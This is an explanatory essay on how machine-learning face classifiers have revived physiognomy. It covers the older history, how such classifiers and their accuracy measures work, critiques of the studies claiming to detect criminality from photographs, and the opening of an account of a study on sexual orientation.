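# How machine learning revives discredited sciences, and how peer review responds

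## What is physiognomy, and what does a face classifier add to it?

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring a person's character or inner nature from bodily appearance, chiefly the face. People have practised it since at least ancient Mesopotamia, and many educated Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries considered it a science. Scientists now class it as a pseudoscience. Since 2016, though, researchers in machine learning (the branch of computing in which programs find patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules) have published papers that claim to infer criminality, sexual orientation, trustworthiness and personality from photographs of faces. *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, a May 2017 essay by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, connected two such papers, both on criminality, with the older tradition and its racism. A face classifier adds a new way of measuring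 faces, but most of the objections that discredited the older physiognomy concern the inference from appearance to inner nature, so they still apply.

### From omens to the born criminal

The Babylonians treated facial features as omens of a person's future. The earliest surviving Greek treatise on physiognomy circulated under Aristotle's name. In the Renaissance, Giambattista della Porta printed human and animal heads side by side. His theory, a Getty article explains, was that people who look like an animal share its traits. Physiognomy's modern popularity began with Johann Caspar Lavater, a Swiss theologian whose four illustrated volumes appeared between 1775 and 1778 and were widely read, according to Daub (2018). Lavater trusted his intuition and wrote that a man is handsome "in proportion as he is morally good".

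A century later Cesare Lombroso, an Italian army doctor turned psychiatrist, wanted measurements. In *Criminal Man, According to the Classification of Cesare Lombroso* (1911), he recalled opening the skull of a dead prisoner named Vilella and finding a hollow at the back, where he expected a small spine of bone. He knew such hollows from lower animals, especially rodents. He concluded that the criminal was "atavistic", a throwback to primitive humanity, and that this explained the large jaws, high cheekbones, handle-shaped ears and insensibility to pain that he believed criminals shared with "savages" and apes. Lombroso remembered Vilella as a famous brigand. The University of Pavia History Museum, which spells the name Villella, describes a farmer who was suspected of banditry and sentenced three times for theft, so the man whose skull inspired the theory may have been only a minor criminal.

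Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" for the breeding of supposedly better people, hoped that averaging photographs of convicts would reveal criminal types. *Composite Portraits* (1878) describes how he stacked portraits in front of a camera and exposed one plate to each in turn. Eight portraits at ten seconds apiece gave a single averaged face, sharp where the eight agreed and blurred where they differed. He had a large collection of prison photographs, including men convicted of manslaughter and violent robbery, but the averaged faces were better looking than the men themselves. The "special villainous irregularities" had vanished, Galton wrote, and "the common humanity that underlies them has prevailed". The MIT Press Reader's *Darwin, Expression, and the Lasting Legacy of Eugenics* recounts how he went on to use the same method to build a "Jewish type"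 from photographs of boys at a London school.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, describe how physiognomy, eugenics and phrenology (the reading of character from bumps on the skull) helped to justify slavery, colonial dispossession and forced sterilisation. They say American sterilisation law set a precedent for the racial laws of Nazi Germany, which had sterilised more than 400,000 people against their will by 1945. Lombroso saw himself as a humane reformer who wanted to cure offenders, and he took pride in America's juvenile courts and probation system. He also reported with satisfaction that American courts called on anthropologists in every important criminal trial. Becky Little, writing for History.com, quotes the sociologist Charles Ellwood, who in 1912 wanted Lombroso's books in the library of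 every criminal judge.

Accounts differ on when physiognomy collapsed. Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, holds that science had already discredited it when Galton began his experiments in 1877. Andrews and colleagues say it fell out of favour with the fall of the Third Reich. Both can be right, since policies based on physiognomy continued long after science had rejected it.

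### Why scientists abandoned it

The objection that physiognomy lacks a causal explanation is nearly as old as the practice. Galen, the Greek physician whose work shaped medicine until the seventeenth century, complained that physiognomists observed that hairy chests and hot tempers went together but never said why. Physiognomists have since offered reasons, from animal essences to atavism, but Goldenfein notes that no stable and accepted theory ever emerged.

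Lavater's sharpest critic was Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, a physicist in Göttingen who answered him at the height of the craze. In *On Physiognomy; Against the Physiognomists* (1778), Lichtenberg defined physiognomy strictly, as reading lasting character from the fixed form of the face. He distinguished it from pathognomy, the reading of passing emotions from expressions, which he thought had some merit. He conceded that a person's inner life leaves some trace on the face, since everything has causes and leaves effects. But climate, illness, food, bad nursing and accidents leave traces too, and a reader cannot tell which cause produced a given mark. Lichtenberg suspected that the regular features of the nobility, which a physiognomist would have credited to noble souls, came from gentler childhoods, since influences that only colour an adult's skin can bend a child's soft bones.

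Lichtenberg mocked the idea of a deeper link between face and soul by asking whether, if a flat nose means malice, a man becomes malicious when someone presses his nose flat. He also compared physiognomy with weather forecasting. In 1778, forecasters could not say whether the sun would shine in two days' time, though the weather is far simpler than a human life. Forecasting has since improved greatly, as he expected. This somewhat weakens the comparison, but his argument about overlapping causes does not depend on it.

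Lombroso had no control group, meaning people without the trait in question who are otherwise like those who have it. Kaufmann and Vestad (2023), in *Biology and Criminology*, quote his table of armpit temperatures for fifteen criminals, including two murderers, three revolutionaries and a swindler who seems to have had a fever. The average was 99.32 degrees Fahrenheit, which Lombroso called slightly above normal. The table includes no measurements of non-criminals taken in the same laboratory at the same hour. Contemporaries noticed such weaknesses in his work. *The Criminal Type*, an 1895 article in *The Hospital*, warned that his findings on female prisoners often rested on no more than twenty cases.

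Driver (1957), in *Pioneers in Criminology XIV*, summarises a large study by Charles Goring, an English prison doctor. Over twelve years, Goring and his helpers recorded 96 traits in each of more than 3,000 convicts. They compared some of these traits with figures for Oxford and Cambridge students, schoolboys, London professors, German recruits and British Royal Engineers. Goring corrected for age, stature and intelligence, which are all correlated with differences in the face and skull. Among 37 physical traits, the average correlation with type of crime was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Chance alone would have produced about 0.075. A 1913 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive described Oxford students as "almost identical with criminals in mean head index".

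Goring refuted the idea of a criminal face but still believed that criminals were inferior. He found convicts shorter and lighter than the general population, and he thought defective intelligence was the main inborn cause of crime. He recognized that class explained part of the difference in build, and that weaker men were less likely to escape the police. Lichtenberg's problem had returned with better data, and so had the trouble with prestige. *Science and Pseudo-Science* (1917) blamed the public's appetite for the idea of the hereditary criminal on the word "scientific", which people took to mean "true" when it meant only "methodical".

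### How a face classifier works

A face classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category, or a score for how likely the category is. Researchers build one in five steps and do all the reasoning about faces in the first two.

Researchers begin by collecting photographs, often thousands of them, from dating sites, police files, social media or a search engine. They then give each photograph a *label*, such as "convicted" or "not convicted", which is the category that the model must learn and that everyone from then on treats as the truth. Usually, though, the researchers want to know about a *construct*, a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or criminality. They have to measure it through a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for it, such as answers to test questions for intelligence or an arrest record for criminality. Goring supposed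 that all men have some degree of "criminal diathesis", an inborn leaning towards crime, but admitted that he could not measure it and used convictions and years in prison instead. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to capture. A count of arrests has little construct validity as a measure of dishonesty if the police patrol one district and ignore another.

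In the third step, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers. A digital photograph is already stored as numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point, so a picture of 224 by 224 points contains 150,528. The network reduces these to a few hundred or a few thousand through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers often use a network already trained to tell people apart, because its numbers summarise faces well. The numbers aren't labelled with the features they measure. One may vary with the width of the jaw, and another with a combination of the jaw, a shadow and the tilt of the head.

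The fourth step puts a simple classifier on top. It gives each number *z* a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

During training, a program adjusts the weights until *p* is high for photographs with the label and low for those without it. This procedure gives weight to any number that helps separate the two groups, whether or not that number has anything to do with character, bones or biology.

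The last step is to test the model on held-out images, which are photographs the researchers set aside at the start. A common score is the *AUC*, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of the target group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. At 0.8, a randomly chosen convict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-convict four times in five. This does not mean the classifier would be right about four in five people on the street, because of the *base rate*, the share of a population that belongs to the target group. Suppose the base rate is one in a hundred, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of members and 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it flags 90 members and 990 others, so eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. In a test set with equal numbers of both groups, the same classifier would be 90 per cent accurate.

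The held-out test is an advance on Lombroso. A model that has memorised its training photographs, or learned a chance pattern in them, will usually fail it. But the held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, so they share its flaws. For example, a researcher might collect a thousand police photographs taken against a grey wall and a thousand portraits from company websites, shuffle them, and set a fifth aside for testing. The grey wall appears in both parts in the same proportion, so a model that has learned only "grey wall means criminal" will get a nearly perfect score. The wall is a *confound*, a factor unrelated to the claim that differs between the groups compared and can by itself produce the result. When a model uses such an incidental feature of the data in place of the intended one, the feature is a *shortcut*. File type can also be a shortcut if it differs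 between the groups.

Andrews and colleagues examine a 2020 study by Kabir and others, who reported 89.5 per cent accuracy at sorting faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal". Kabir's team never explained where the labels came from. Andrews and colleagues think it highly probable that they were search terms, and they judge that the sample faces labelled autistic all belong to people with chromosomal disorders, which do affect facial appearance. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* adds that the sample "normal" faces were studio photographs of models, while the "drug addict" faces were arrest photographs, including one of the golfer Tiger Woods. Testing the classifier on held-out images from that collection could only have shown that it recognised arrest photographs.

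Defenders of such studies argue that a pattern strong enough to hold in new images must have something real behind it. Andrews and colleagues accept that the pattern exists, as Lichtenberg would have, but the accuracy figure can't show which of many possible causes produced it. The cause could be the defendant's nature, the photographer's lighting or the shirt the defendant could afford. Galton's composites kept what the faces had in common and blurred the rest, which is why the criminal type disappeared from them. A classifier instead keeps whatever differs between two groups of photographs, and because any two groups differ in something, it will rarely find no difference.

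Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) describes advocates who stress that computers catch minute details no human observer could see, and with less bias. The claim about detail is fair. A network also gives the same answer to the same picture every time, whereas Lombroso's followers could not agree on the marks of the criminal. The claim about bias is harder to accept, since people chose the pictures and the labels. It is also an old claim, as Galton too recommended gathering facts "without any theory". But a network is harder to check, because its critics have no list of features to measure, as Goring had when he tested the signs Lombroso named.

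The McGill writer gave his photograph to a face-reading app, which described him as bear-like and "choleric-melancholic". When he took another photograph in the same clothes and light, but smiling, the app compared him to a horse and gave him a different temperament. A test of one app on one man proves little about the published studies. But the app was supposed to read his nature, and its reading changed with a smile, which belongs to Lichtenberg's pathognomy.

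### Agreement and accuracy

Face reading appeals to people largely because it seems to work in daily life. People glance at a stranger and feel that they know something about them, and others who see the same face tend to feel the same. Psychologists have studied these *first impressions*, the judgments observers make from a face, for decades. In a 2006 experiment, Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people faces for a tenth of a second and found that these viewers' ratings of traits such as trustworthiness closely matched those of people who could look for as long as they liked.

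People can agree in their impressions of a stranger and all be wrong. Driver reports that Goring compared a composite of thirty imagined portraits of criminals with a composite of thirty photographs of actual criminals, and found a marked contrast. People shared an idea of what a criminal looked like, but it was not much like the convicts' actual appearance.

To test whether a judgement from a face is accurate, researchers have to compare it with what the person goes on to do. They disagree about how accurate such judgements are. Goldenfein cites Valla, Ceci and Williams, who argued in 2011 that a still face "may be informative" about criminality and pointed to several studies in which observers had beaten chance. Christopher Olivola and Todorov, using more than a million judgements from a popular website, found in 2010 that people guessed strangers' characteristics less accurately from their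 looks than they would have by ignoring looks and going by the base rate. The two findings are compatible, because observers can do slightly better than chance and still rely on faces far more than they should.

A face classifier learns to predict the labels it is trained on. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang drew wide criticism for a paper in which they tried to tell convicts from other men by their photographs. Wu followed it with a study of women's faces that young Chinese men had sorted under words such as "sweet" and "pompous". A model trained on those labels can learn to predict what such men will think of a face, but not what the women are like. Wu agreed, telling Undark that the study "concludes NOTHING about the validity of these perceptions".

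Labels that look objective can also reflect people's impressions of faces. Suppose judges and juries share the common idea of what a criminal looks like and are slightly more likely to convict men who fit it. Court records will then show a link between face and conviction, even if faces have no link to crime. A classifier trained on those records will learn the link and pass a test on held-out records.

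## Can a neural network recognise a criminal from a photograph?

No study has shown that a neural network can recognise a criminal from a photograph. Neural networks have separated photographs of convicted or arrested people from photographs of others with up to 97 per cent accuracy. But in the best-known studies the two sets of photographs came from different sources, and a network could have reached those scores by telling the sources apart. The labels are also doubtful, because an arrest or a conviction depends on the police and the courts as well as on what a person did, and there is evidence that it depends partly on the person's face.

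### Wu and Zhang's photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), whose paper and later reply appear together as *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, expected to refute physiognomy. They chose criminality because they reasoned that crime requires so many abnormal traits that criminals should be among the easiest people to identify, if faces reflect character at all. If classifiers couldn't identify them, researchers could reject physiognomy altogether.

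The study used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair, scars or other markings. A program collected 1,126 of these from the web. They showed waiters, truck drivers, estate agents, doctors and professors, among others, and about half of the men had degrees. The other 730 photographs showed the "criminals". Chinese police authorities had published 330 of these men as wanted suspects, and one city's police department supplied the rest of the photographs under a confidentiality agreement. The offences ranged from murder and rape to forgery and corruption. The paper lists 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which adds up to 771 rather than 730.

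Wu and Zhang cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the tones. They then trained four kinds of classifier. Three used measurements of the face, such as the positions of the corners of the eyes and mouth. Logistic regression is the weighted sum described in the previous section. K-nearest neighbours gives each face the most common label among its closest matches in the training set. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The fourth, a convolutional neural network, is designed for images and worked directly from the picture.

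They divided the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been tested. The neural network was right 89.51 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.954. The other three had AUCs between 0.867 and 0.930. For comparison, declaring every man innocent would have been right 61 per cent of the time, because most of the men were non-criminals.

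Wu and Zhang also named three features that differed between the groups. The criminals' upper lips curved more, the inner corners of their eyes were closer together, and lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth met at a narrower angle. In their table of averages, the differences are about 20 per cent for the lip, 6 per cent for the eyes and 23 per cent for the mouth angle. (Wu and Zhang swap the lip and mouth figures in their text.) These percentages are based on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not on measurements in millimetres or degrees.

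Wu and Zhang averaged the criminal and non-criminal faces separately, much as Galton had done, and the two averages looked almost the same to them. They concluded that there were four types of criminal face rather than one, and that criminals' faces vary more than other people's. They called the second finding a "law of normality".

In "Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images", Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang did more checking than some of their critics acknowledged. When they gave the photographs random labels, the classifiers scored 48 per cent, no better than chance, so the original result did not come from memorising a small set of pictures. They also added visible noise to the photographs to mask any trace of particular cameras, and the neural network still reached 77 per cent. But a classifier that relied on the source of the photographs would also fail the random-label test, because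 random labels break the link between label and source as well as the link between label and face. The added noise would not remove differences in expression, such as a smile.

### Smiles, collars and social class

The paper caused an immediate outcry. The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016) quoted the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who called the paper "literal phrenology" with machine learning in place of calipers. Others tried to work out what the classifiers had detected instead of criminality.

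Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from a university course, proposes that the classifiers had detected smiles. A smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart and straightens the upper lip, which would account for two of the three features. In the six sample photographs that Wu and Zhang printed, the three criminals frown or scowl and the three other men smile faintly. The critics saw the same contrast in the averaged faces, which Wu and Zhang had found hardly distinguishable. The sources of the photographs could explain it, since companies and professionals pick flattering pictures for their websites, while pictures in police notices are not chosen to flatter the suspect. If this is right, the classifiers picked up the passing expression, which Lichtenberg called pathognomy, rather than the fixed form of the face.

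The critics' case is good but incomplete. They had only a handful of images to judge from, and a smile does not explain why the criminals' eyes were closer together. Their case gets some support from *The face of crime* (Sheldon, Corcoran and Trent, 2021), which tested whether people could tell photographs of convicted criminals from those of matched controls and found that apparent happiness distinguished the two.

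Wu and Zhang replied in 2017 that they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiles, but not for faint ones. They reported that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the averaged non-criminal faces, even when told to look for them, but thought the men seemed somewhat more relaxed. Wu and Zhang wondered whether Western and Chinese viewers read the faces differently. Calling Bullshit describes this suggestion as intriguing, but it does little to support the original claim, because relaxation is also an expression. A man posing for his employer's website may be more at ease than a man posing for a government identity card.

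Other critics had noticed that some of the men wore white collars and others did not. Wu and Zhang had a better answer to this, since they had cropped out the clothes before training. But they admitted that the collars pointed to a lack of control for social class. They had not controlled for it because the police data were confidential, and they apologised to readers for not saying so. They guessed that their classifiers would do worse if they could control for it. One group included professors and lawyers, and much of the other came from a city's police files, so class could easily have affected how the faces looked. Lichtenberg had suspected that class shaped the regular features of the nobility.

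Wu and Zhang also accused journalists of ignoring the base rate. Suppose the classifier flags Wu himself. It flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men, and Wu and Zhang took China's crime rate of 0.36 per cent as the share of criminals in the population. The probability that Wu is a criminal is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4 per cent. The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to give such a tool to the police, which Wu and Zhang said they strongly opposed. It is no defence of the finding. A probability of 4.4 per cent is twelve times the base rate, and if a photograph alone could really raise the odds that much, Lombroso would have been right that faces betray criminals.

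Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates how many people would be falsely accused if a city used a criminal detector on everyone. He assumes that 90 per cent of the people it flags are criminals and that it finds 90 per cent of the criminals there are. For London, with 9.6 million people of whom 1 to 2 per cent are criminals, he calculates 9,600 to 19,200 false accusations. This is far too low, because when criminals are so rare, a detector that is right about 90 per cent of people cannot also be right about 90 per cent of those it flags. With Wu and Zhang's false alarm rate of 7 per cent, it would flag about 660,000 innocent Londoners.

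### Mugshots against everyone else

In 2020 Harrisburg University announced software that it described as 80 per cent accurate "with no racial bias", then took the announcement down. In the same year Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals with 97 per cent accuracy. Their paper was later retracted because, according to the notice, they had not sought ethics approval. For criminals they used 5,000 mugshots of arrested people from a database of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. For non-criminals they used 5,000 faces from five collections assembled by other researchers. They kept only neutral expressions, cropped every picture to the face, converted it to greyscale and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels.

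They worried most about sex. Women made up 4 per cent of the criminal set and 25 per cent of the other, so a network could gain something by guessing that women were innocent. Hashemi and Hall repeated the experiment with men only and got almost the same result. That was a sensible check, but it covered a difference that only partly followed the labels. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, identified several others that followed them without exception:

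| | "Criminal" images | "Non-criminal" images |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One NIST database | Five other collections |
| Camera | One Kodak model | Various cameras |
| Subject | A printed photograph | A live person |
| File format | PNG, which keeps every detail | JPG, which discards some |
| Greyscale | Grey from the start | Converted from colour by Hashemi and Hall |

The network could have used any of these differences as a shortcut. Digital sensors, for example, leave a faint pattern of noise in every picture they take, which forensic examiners use to match photographs to cameras, sometimes with neural networks. NIST had digitised all its printed mugshots in the same way with the same model of camera, a Kodak MegaPixel1, so Hashemi and Hall may have trained their network to recognise that camera's output. Resizing the images to 128 pixels across could have added another clue, because it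 shrank every mugshot but enlarged some of the other faces, which were only 87 pixels across, and enlarging a picture tends to blur it.

Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that differences in camera, lighting, angle and background "might have slightly contributed" to the result, and that it would be too ambitious to expect the same accuracy elsewhere. But they had not measured the contribution, so they had no basis for the word "slightly". Bowyer and colleagues think it "infinitely more likely" that the network used only these differences. They also could not reconcile the 8,401 mugshots Hashemi and Hall started from with NIST's listing of 3,248 images of 1,573 people. If NIST's count is right, the 5,000 mugshots must include many repeats, and some of the same faces may have appeared in both training and test.

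Bowyer and colleagues built a deliberately simple classifier to show how easily such a score can arise. They took 1,721 NIST mugshots and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of portraits from the web. They reduced each picture to 9,000 numbers that record the direction of the edges in each small patch, and trained a support vector machine on 60 per cent of the pictures. It classified 95.86 per cent of the rest correctly.

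To test whether the classifier was detecting criminality, Bowyer and colleagues ran it on 689 portraits from FERET, another research collection, whose subjects they expected to include almost no convicts. It labelled 63 per cent of them criminal. A real detector of criminality would have labelled hardly any, and random guessing would have labelled about half. Perhaps the classifier had learned something like the difference between a posed portrait and a snapshot.

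An accuracy near 97 per cent is therefore no evidence of a criminal face when the two groups of photographs come from different collections. Hashemi and Hall's network may have worked differently, since Bowyer and colleagues used another classifier and comparison group. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper in which the data for each label come from entirely different sources, and they note that none of the criminality papers tested its classifier on an unrelated collection.

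Wu and Zhang photographed ten male students four times each, in different surroundings, and found that their classifiers gave consistent results more than 83 per cent of the time. But they did not report how many of the students were consistently classified as criminals.

The objection about sources also applies to Wu and Zhang's main experiment, in which the police supplied or published one group of photographs and the other came from the web. It is somewhat weaker there because Wu and Zhang had tried to remove the traces of file compression and of individual cameras, and classifiers that used only the positions of points on the face were still 79 to 84 per cent accurate. Expression and social class could still explain the result, since both can change the positions of those points.

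Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024) later used the same design in *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*. They compared photographs of Illinois prisoners with faces from a separate research database and reported an accuracy of 0.93. They knew that networks can learn false associations, and hoped to avoid them by cutting each face into regions such as the ear, the nose and the mouth. But a nose cropped from a prison photograph still shows the effects of the prison's camera and lighting. They cite Hashemi and Hall's result without mentioning the retraction, and they describe Bowyer and colleagues as having demonstrated the potential of such systems, though that paper argues the opposite.

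### Five photographs from one life

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that better photographs would not make the idea work, because nobody can say which faces should be labelled criminal. They imagine five pictures of the same person. In picture A, the person has never thought of committing a crime. In picture B, the person has imagined the perfect crime and intends to commit it. Picture C shows the person after the crime but still free, picture D in prison, and picture E after release.

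Suppose a programmer has five photographs of the same person, taken before he intends a crime (A), once he intends it (B), after he commits it (C), after his conviction (D) and after his release from prison (E). The programmer has to decide which to label "criminal". Labelling all five means believing, with Lombroso, that some people are born criminals and that their faces always show it. Starting at B means believing that the intention changes the face, starting at C that the crime does, and starting at D that the conviction does. A programmer who starts at D must also decide whether release from prison reverses the change. Bowyer and colleagues know of nobody who defends these last positions.

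Whether someone counts as a criminal also depends on the law, which can change while the person's face stays the same. Marijuana is illegal under US federal law but not under the laws of some states, so a user could stop being a criminal under state law by crossing a border. Rape within marriage became a crime in the various American states only between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, so whether a husband who committed it was a criminal depended on the state and the year.

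Both published studies seem to need the first answer, that all five pictures are criminal. Wu and Zhang asked which features of a face "betray its owner's propensity for crimes", and Hashemi and Hall wrote of criminal "tendency". But neither pair labelled their photographs that way. Anyone in their non-criminal sets who later committed a crime was in the same position as picture A, and the networks were trained to classify that face as non-criminal.

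This argument is strong against a general detector of criminality but weaker against a narrower claim. A researcher could define the label as "convicted of robbery in England before the age of forty" and ask only whether faces predict it a little better than chance. Poverty, old injuries or the way other people treat someone might produce such a link, even if nobody is born a criminal and no crime alters a face. Bowyer and colleagues mention another possible cause themselves, fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which result from drinking in pregnancy and can affect both the face and behaviour, though the vast majority of criminals do not have them. The five photographs therefore do not justify their conclusion that every attempt is "necessarily doomed to fail". Testing whether a weak correlation of the narrow kind exists would require data with reliable labels.

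### Arrest, conviction and guilt

American police take a mugshot when they book someone, before any court has heard the case. Bowyer and colleagues searched the notes that accompany the NIST database for "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of these words. Hashemi and Hall's criminals were people the police had arrested, as they once arrested Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. Wu and Zhang described their 730 men as convicted, but 330 of them came from notices for wanted suspects, who have usually not yet stood trial.

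A conviction does not prove that someone committed a crime. About 95 per cent of American convictions follow a plea deal, and Bowyer and colleagues cite figures showing that 15 per cent of people later exonerated had pleaded guilty. Among those exonerated of drug crimes, the share was 66 per cent. Researchers also cannot confirm that the people in a non-criminal set have never broken the law.

Random labelling mistakes would mostly make the classifier's task harder, so a high score would be more impressive. Mistakes that depend on the face are more serious, because a network can learn them. Criminologists made this objection to Wu and Zhang's labels. Privacy International's *Chinese researchers claim AI can spot criminal faces* reports that the labels reflected many judgements by police, prosecutors and courts that a man's looks could have influenced.

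Funk, Walker and Todorov, in *Modelling perceptions of criminality and remorse from faces*, note that people whose faces look criminal are more likely to be picked out of police line-ups and to receive guilty verdicts. In an experiment reported by the American radio station WCLK (2015), volunteers rated the trustworthiness of prisoners from their photographs, without knowing their crimes or sentences. The less trustworthy a man looked, the more likely he was to be on death row. John Paul Wilson, the psychologist who led the study, repeated it with men whose murder charges had later been dismissed and found the same link, which guilt could not explain in their case. Calling Bullshit concludes that Wu and Zhang's network may have learned which faces are "convictable, rather than criminal", but concedes that most of the research on such bias comes from the United States, whose courts work differently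 from China's.

Wu and Zhang conceded this point, writing that treating convictions as the truth for a machine to learn was "a serious oversight on our part". They still thought the problem could be solved, arguing that well-trained experts could try to make legal decisions that ignored the faces of the accused, and that machine learning could detect human prejudice as well as reinforce it. Both may be true, but their own labels did not come from such a process. One of their results even suggests that their data were biased. They showed fifty students the averaged faces of their four criminal types and three non-criminal types, without explaining what they were, and the students' guesses about which looked criminal tended to match the labels. Wu and Zhang found this agreement encouraging, but one would also expect it if stereotypes had influenced who was in the criminal group, or if the criminals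 simply looked less friendly in their photographs.

A stereotype can produce a similar pattern with no criminals involved. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave computer-generated faces of people who do not exist to two vision-language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. These general-purpose AI models take images and text as input and answer in text or images. The researchers asked the models to make each person look like someone with a criminal record, or like someone without one, and in one version of the request they ruled out mugshots and placards. The models complied more than 97 per cent of the time.

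Datta and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell the two sets of altered faces apart. Their average accuracies ranged from 71 to 87 per cent, varying by about ten points between runs. When both sets came from the same request, the classifiers did roughly as well as chance. Since none of the people in the pictures existed, the classifiers can only have learned how the models that altered the faces depict criminals. The highest average is close to the 89.5 per cent accuracy that Wu and Zhang reported for real men.

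### Designing a fair test

A fair test has to take both groups of photographs from the same source, because the source can affect how accurately people judge faces. According to Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, people guessed strangers' social class correctly about 57 per cent of the time from dating-site pictures, but only 51.5 per cent of the time from photographs taken under standard conditions.

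Research on whether people can recognise criminals from photographs has followed a similar course. Goldenfein defends face reading by citing a study by Valla, Ceci and Williams. That study mixed mugshots of arrested people with campus photographs of students, so its volunteers could have succeeded by noticing where a picture came from. Bowyer and colleagues describe a later study, from 2018, that used photographs from a single source. Its volunteers still did slightly better than chance, but the study concluded that things other than the face probably drove many of their decisions.

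Bowyer and colleagues suggest two experiments for researchers who remain unconvinced. The first uses pairs of identical twins, one with a criminal record and one without. The second uses pairs cropped from a single group photograph, for example of a sports team or a band, with a member who has a record matched to the most similar-looking member who has none. In both, the classifier must pick the person with the record, and guessing would succeed half the time.

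A group photograph of teammates is a better test of what Wu and Zhang and Hashemi and Hall claimed than photographs of identical twins. Teammates have different faces but share the camera, lighting, file format and occasion, and often their age and background. Identical twins inherit the same facial features, so if a classifier failed to tell them apart, Lombroso could still reply that both were born criminals and only one had been caught. Twins would instead test whether a criminal life leaves marks on the face.

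Shared photographs have misled researchers before, in work on recognising relatives. One widely used dataset contained pairs of parents and children, with both faces in each pair cropped from the same photograph. Bowyer and colleagues recount that critics beat several published methods by comparing only the colours of the two crops, without analysing the faces. This worked because sharing a photograph distinguished the true relatives from other pairs. In the proposed test for criminality, every pair would share a photograph, so this cue could not help.

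The photographs should still date from before the first arrest, because prison can change how a person looks, and the researchers should match expressions and grooming as closely as they can. Researchers who try enough versions of a classifier on the same pairs will eventually find one that scores well by luck. To prevent this, Bowyer and colleagues recommend keeping the test pictures secret and limiting how often anyone may submit a classifier. The hardest part would be labelling who has committed crimes. If two teammates both steal and the police stop only the one who looks like a thief, a classifier trained on police records could pass the test by learning whom the police stop. Researchers would need a measure of offending that does not depend on the police or the courts, such as a confidential survey.

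## Do photographs reveal sexual orientation, and if so, through what?

The photographs that people post of themselves contain information about their sexual orientation. In three studies, classifiers distinguished gay people's dating-site pictures from straight people's more accurately than chance. None of these studies showed that the information lies in the structure of the face. Much of it may come from *self-presentation*, the choices people make about how they look in a picture, such as grooming, glasses, expression, camera angle and lighting. Some may come from how a website or camera processes the file.

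### The dating-site study

For *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski collected public photographs from a US dating website. They started with 130,741 pictures, according to the American broadcaster KQED, and kept those that showed a single face large and clear enough to analyse. This left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, with gay and straight men and women in about equal numbers. All of them were white, and they were labelled gay or straight according to their own profiles.

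This design avoids two faults of the criminality studies. Both groups of photographs came from the same website, and people looking for a partner have little reason to misstate whom they want to meet.

Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a network trained on a million photographs of celebrities to recognise the same person in different pictures. It turns each face into about 4,000 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these numbers and used them as inputs to a logistic regression. They chose this network partly because it has to ignore whatever changes from one picture of a person to the next, so its numbers should mostly describe fixed features.

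With one photograph per person, the classifier had an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs per person, the figures rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges shown the same kind of pictures scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

A second classifier used only the distances between points that software had marked along the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. With five photographs per person, it scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. Wang and Kosinski emphasized the outline result because people cannot easily change the shape of their jaw.

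Wang and Kosinski connected the result with prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, male fetuses exposed to too little androgen, and female fetuses exposed to too much, are more likely to be attracted to their own sex as adults. Androgens are hormones that also affect the growth of the face, so the theory predicts that gay men will have slightly feminine faces and lesbians slightly masculine ones. Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces their classifier ranked as most likely to be gay and found this pattern. The gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, and the lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women.

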